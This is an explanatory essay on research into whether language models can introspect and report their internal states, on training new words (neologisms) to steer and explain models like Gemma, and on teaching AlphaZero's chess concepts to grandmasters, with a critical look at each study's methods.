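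In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) looked for the detector in another open model, Gemma3-27B. They found early features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "No". Naming the concept depends on mostly different mechanisms in later layers, which fits the results for Qwen and Llama.

The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. In snapshots of a model called OLMo, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. This training can also hide the ability. Macar and colleagues suspected that Gemma had learned to deny having thoughts when it learned to refuse requests.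 When they removed the pattern associated with refusals, detection rose from 11% to 64% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to detect.

The wording of the question matters too. *Latent Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can detect earlier injections, found that information about introspection in the prompt helped one Qwen model but reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

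Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the injection experiments could not distinguish a model that detected injections from one that detected only that something was odd, because nothing unusual happened on the other trials. Von Frisch had a similar problem when the kind of food his bees collected varied with its distance. Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only choices were an injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called these trials injections. When "textual manipulation" was also a choice, neither these two models nor Gemma-3-27B reliably told the two kinds of interference apart.

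For these models, "I detect an injected thought" is therefore better translated as "Something is unusual". Singh and colleagues couldn't test the version of Claude used in the original experiment, because only Anthropic has access to its activations. They also argue that real introspection would require a model to represent its own states, and that even perfect detection wouldn't prove that it does. A simple rule could print a warning whenever an activation got too large. An interpreter can still use such a warning, as people use a smoke alarm, but should not rely on a model's account of how an injected thought felt.

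Other tests of self-report have asked models to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict these labels just as well from the input words alone, so the models may have been relying on cues in the question, as the horse Hans did. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by training GPT-4o to make choices according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much weight to give each feature of a product. The model could then report these preferences fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. Because the preferences were random, the model couldn't have learned them from human text. This is good evidence that a model can describe some of its lasting tendencies, but not that it can report what is happening in its activations at the moment.

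### New words for people and machines

Even an accurate report may mislead us if the model's concepts differ from ours. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines need new words (neologisms) for concepts that existing vocabulary does not capture. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". This name suggests that the network has our concept of sentiment. A new word would remind people that the two concepts may differ, and they could use it before they fully understood the network's concept.

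Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that a long enough English description could replace a new word. They accept that it might, but compare this to describing a house every time instead of using the word "house". A word is also easier to combine with other words. Another objection is that models will come to share our concepts as they improve. They reply that systems that surpass people are likely to have more concepts that we lack. The argument that new words are convenient is convincing, but it doesn't show that a model has any concept we couldn't describe.

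Their method teaches a model a new word without changing the rest of the model:

1. Add a word to the model's vocabulary and give it the embedding of some unrelated word as a starting point.
2. Collect requests that contain the new word, such as "Give me a ___ answer". Pair each request with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, to make the first answer more probable relative to the second.

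Training looks for the new embedding e that minimizes the average loss L(x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is a request and y⁺ and y⁻ are two answers to it. The loss is lower when the model favours y⁺. Because the model's weights stay fixed, it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent, and the word can only elicit behaviour the model was already capable of.

Hewitt and colleagues tested new words on Google's Gemma. A word for obeying length limits made it write long answers much more reliably. A word for variety helped in a guessing game with the numbers 1 to 9 by making Gemma's guesses vary much more. Without that word, Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, whereas ten truly random guesses would have a 69% chance.

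These two words were for teaching human concepts to a machine. A third was for Gemma's own concept of a good answer. The researchers had Gemma score several of its answers to each question, then trained the word on the highest and lowest scoring ones. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, the average score was 3.8 out of 5. For "extremely not" good answers, it was 3.2. Asked for a tiramisu recipe of the second kind, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The training examples had never paired the new word with "not", so the word did combine with ordinary English. The refusal also fits the researchers' earlier observation that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores.

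### Asking a model what a new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts and asked Gemma to explain them. Gemma had seen the words only in requests, never with a definition. The researchers had trained one word on wrong answers, and Gemma described the kind of answer that word called for as incomplete, incoherent and "like a digital shrug".

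To check whether such explanations were more than confabulation, the researchers replaced the new word in a request with its explanation and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They called this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers that the explanation closes:

(score with the explanation − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score)

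For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers for the "single sentence" word averaged 1.2, a gap of 41.7 sentences. An explanation that reduced Gemma's average to 15.8 would close 27.1 sentences of that gap, or 65%.

The researchers tested one-word synonyms that Gemma suggested. They also tested longer explanations, which another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, put together from Gemma's answers to a dozen questions about each word.

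| What the word was for | New word | Longer explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the longer explanations worked almost as well as the words themselves, but they weren't necessarily accurate. The explanation of the word for wrong answers was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words, strings of characters and misspellings. It scored higher than the word itself, although nonsense isn't the same as a wrong answer. An exaggerated explanation can therefore score very well on this test.

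It is also unclear how much Gemma's descriptions helped Gemini work out what the new words meant. Gemma's replies often showed a word's effect as well as describing it, so Gemini could have inferred some meanings from how Gemma wrote. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like". To measure how much the descriptions contributed, a third model could explain each word from the same replies with all of Gemma's descriptions removed.

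One of Gemma's synonyms for the "single sentence" word was "lack". A request for "a lack answer" would normally confuse people, but it cut Gemma's average to the 15.8 sentences in the example above. It also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Google made both models, so they may have learned the association from similar training. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Brevity is a familiar concept and only the word for it is strange, so these synonyms are not examples of alien content.

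Another of their words comes closer to a machine's own concept. They trained it on answers that a stronger Gemini model rated as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A person can use this word to get the answers but may still not know what the answers have in common.

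### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev, Been Kim and colleagues tried to teach people chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. They first published the study in 2023, then in a journal in 2025.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the network's activations along the continuation it preferred with those along a worse one. They looked for a list of numbers v, mostly zeros, that satisfied this condition at each step:

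v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is an activation from the better continuation and z⁻ is one from the worse. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If v is (0, 1), z⁺ is (3, 5) and z⁻ is (6, 2), the two sides are 5 and 2, so the condition holds. Each v was a candidate for a concept that guided AlphaZero's choice.

The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly showed a concept, then checked whether it chose the full version's moves in new positions. To test novelty, they extracted one set of basic patterns from AlphaZero's games and another from games between strong human players, and kept a concept if AlphaZero's patterns could reconstruct it more accurately than the human ones. A concept that passes the novelty test is more typical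 of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a grandmaster may still have thought of it.

Four grandmasters took part, each of whom had won some kind of world championship title, according to Hewitt and colleagues. They first chose moves in a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They got no explanation in words. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

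| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve by chance one time in 16. Each stage had only about a dozen puzzles, so the fourth grandmaster's gain amounts to about one more correct answer.

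A small sample would matter less if the aim were only to show that some person can learn such a concept, since one clear case would be enough. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem because something other than learning the concepts could explain the improvement. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the format. They may also have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves by learning its general style, such as its willingness to give up pieces for a better position, rather than any particular concept.

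An experimenter could test these explanations by having a second group of grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves for unrelated concepts before trying the same final puzzles. Half of each group could do the two sets of puzzles in the opposite order, in case one set was harder. If the players who studied the relevant concepts improved more, that would be much better evidence that they had learned those concepts. Those players could then name a concept and try to teach it to others using positions they chose themselves. If the others also began to find AlphaZero's moves in new positions, the name would serve the purpose Hewitt and colleagues intend for a neologism.
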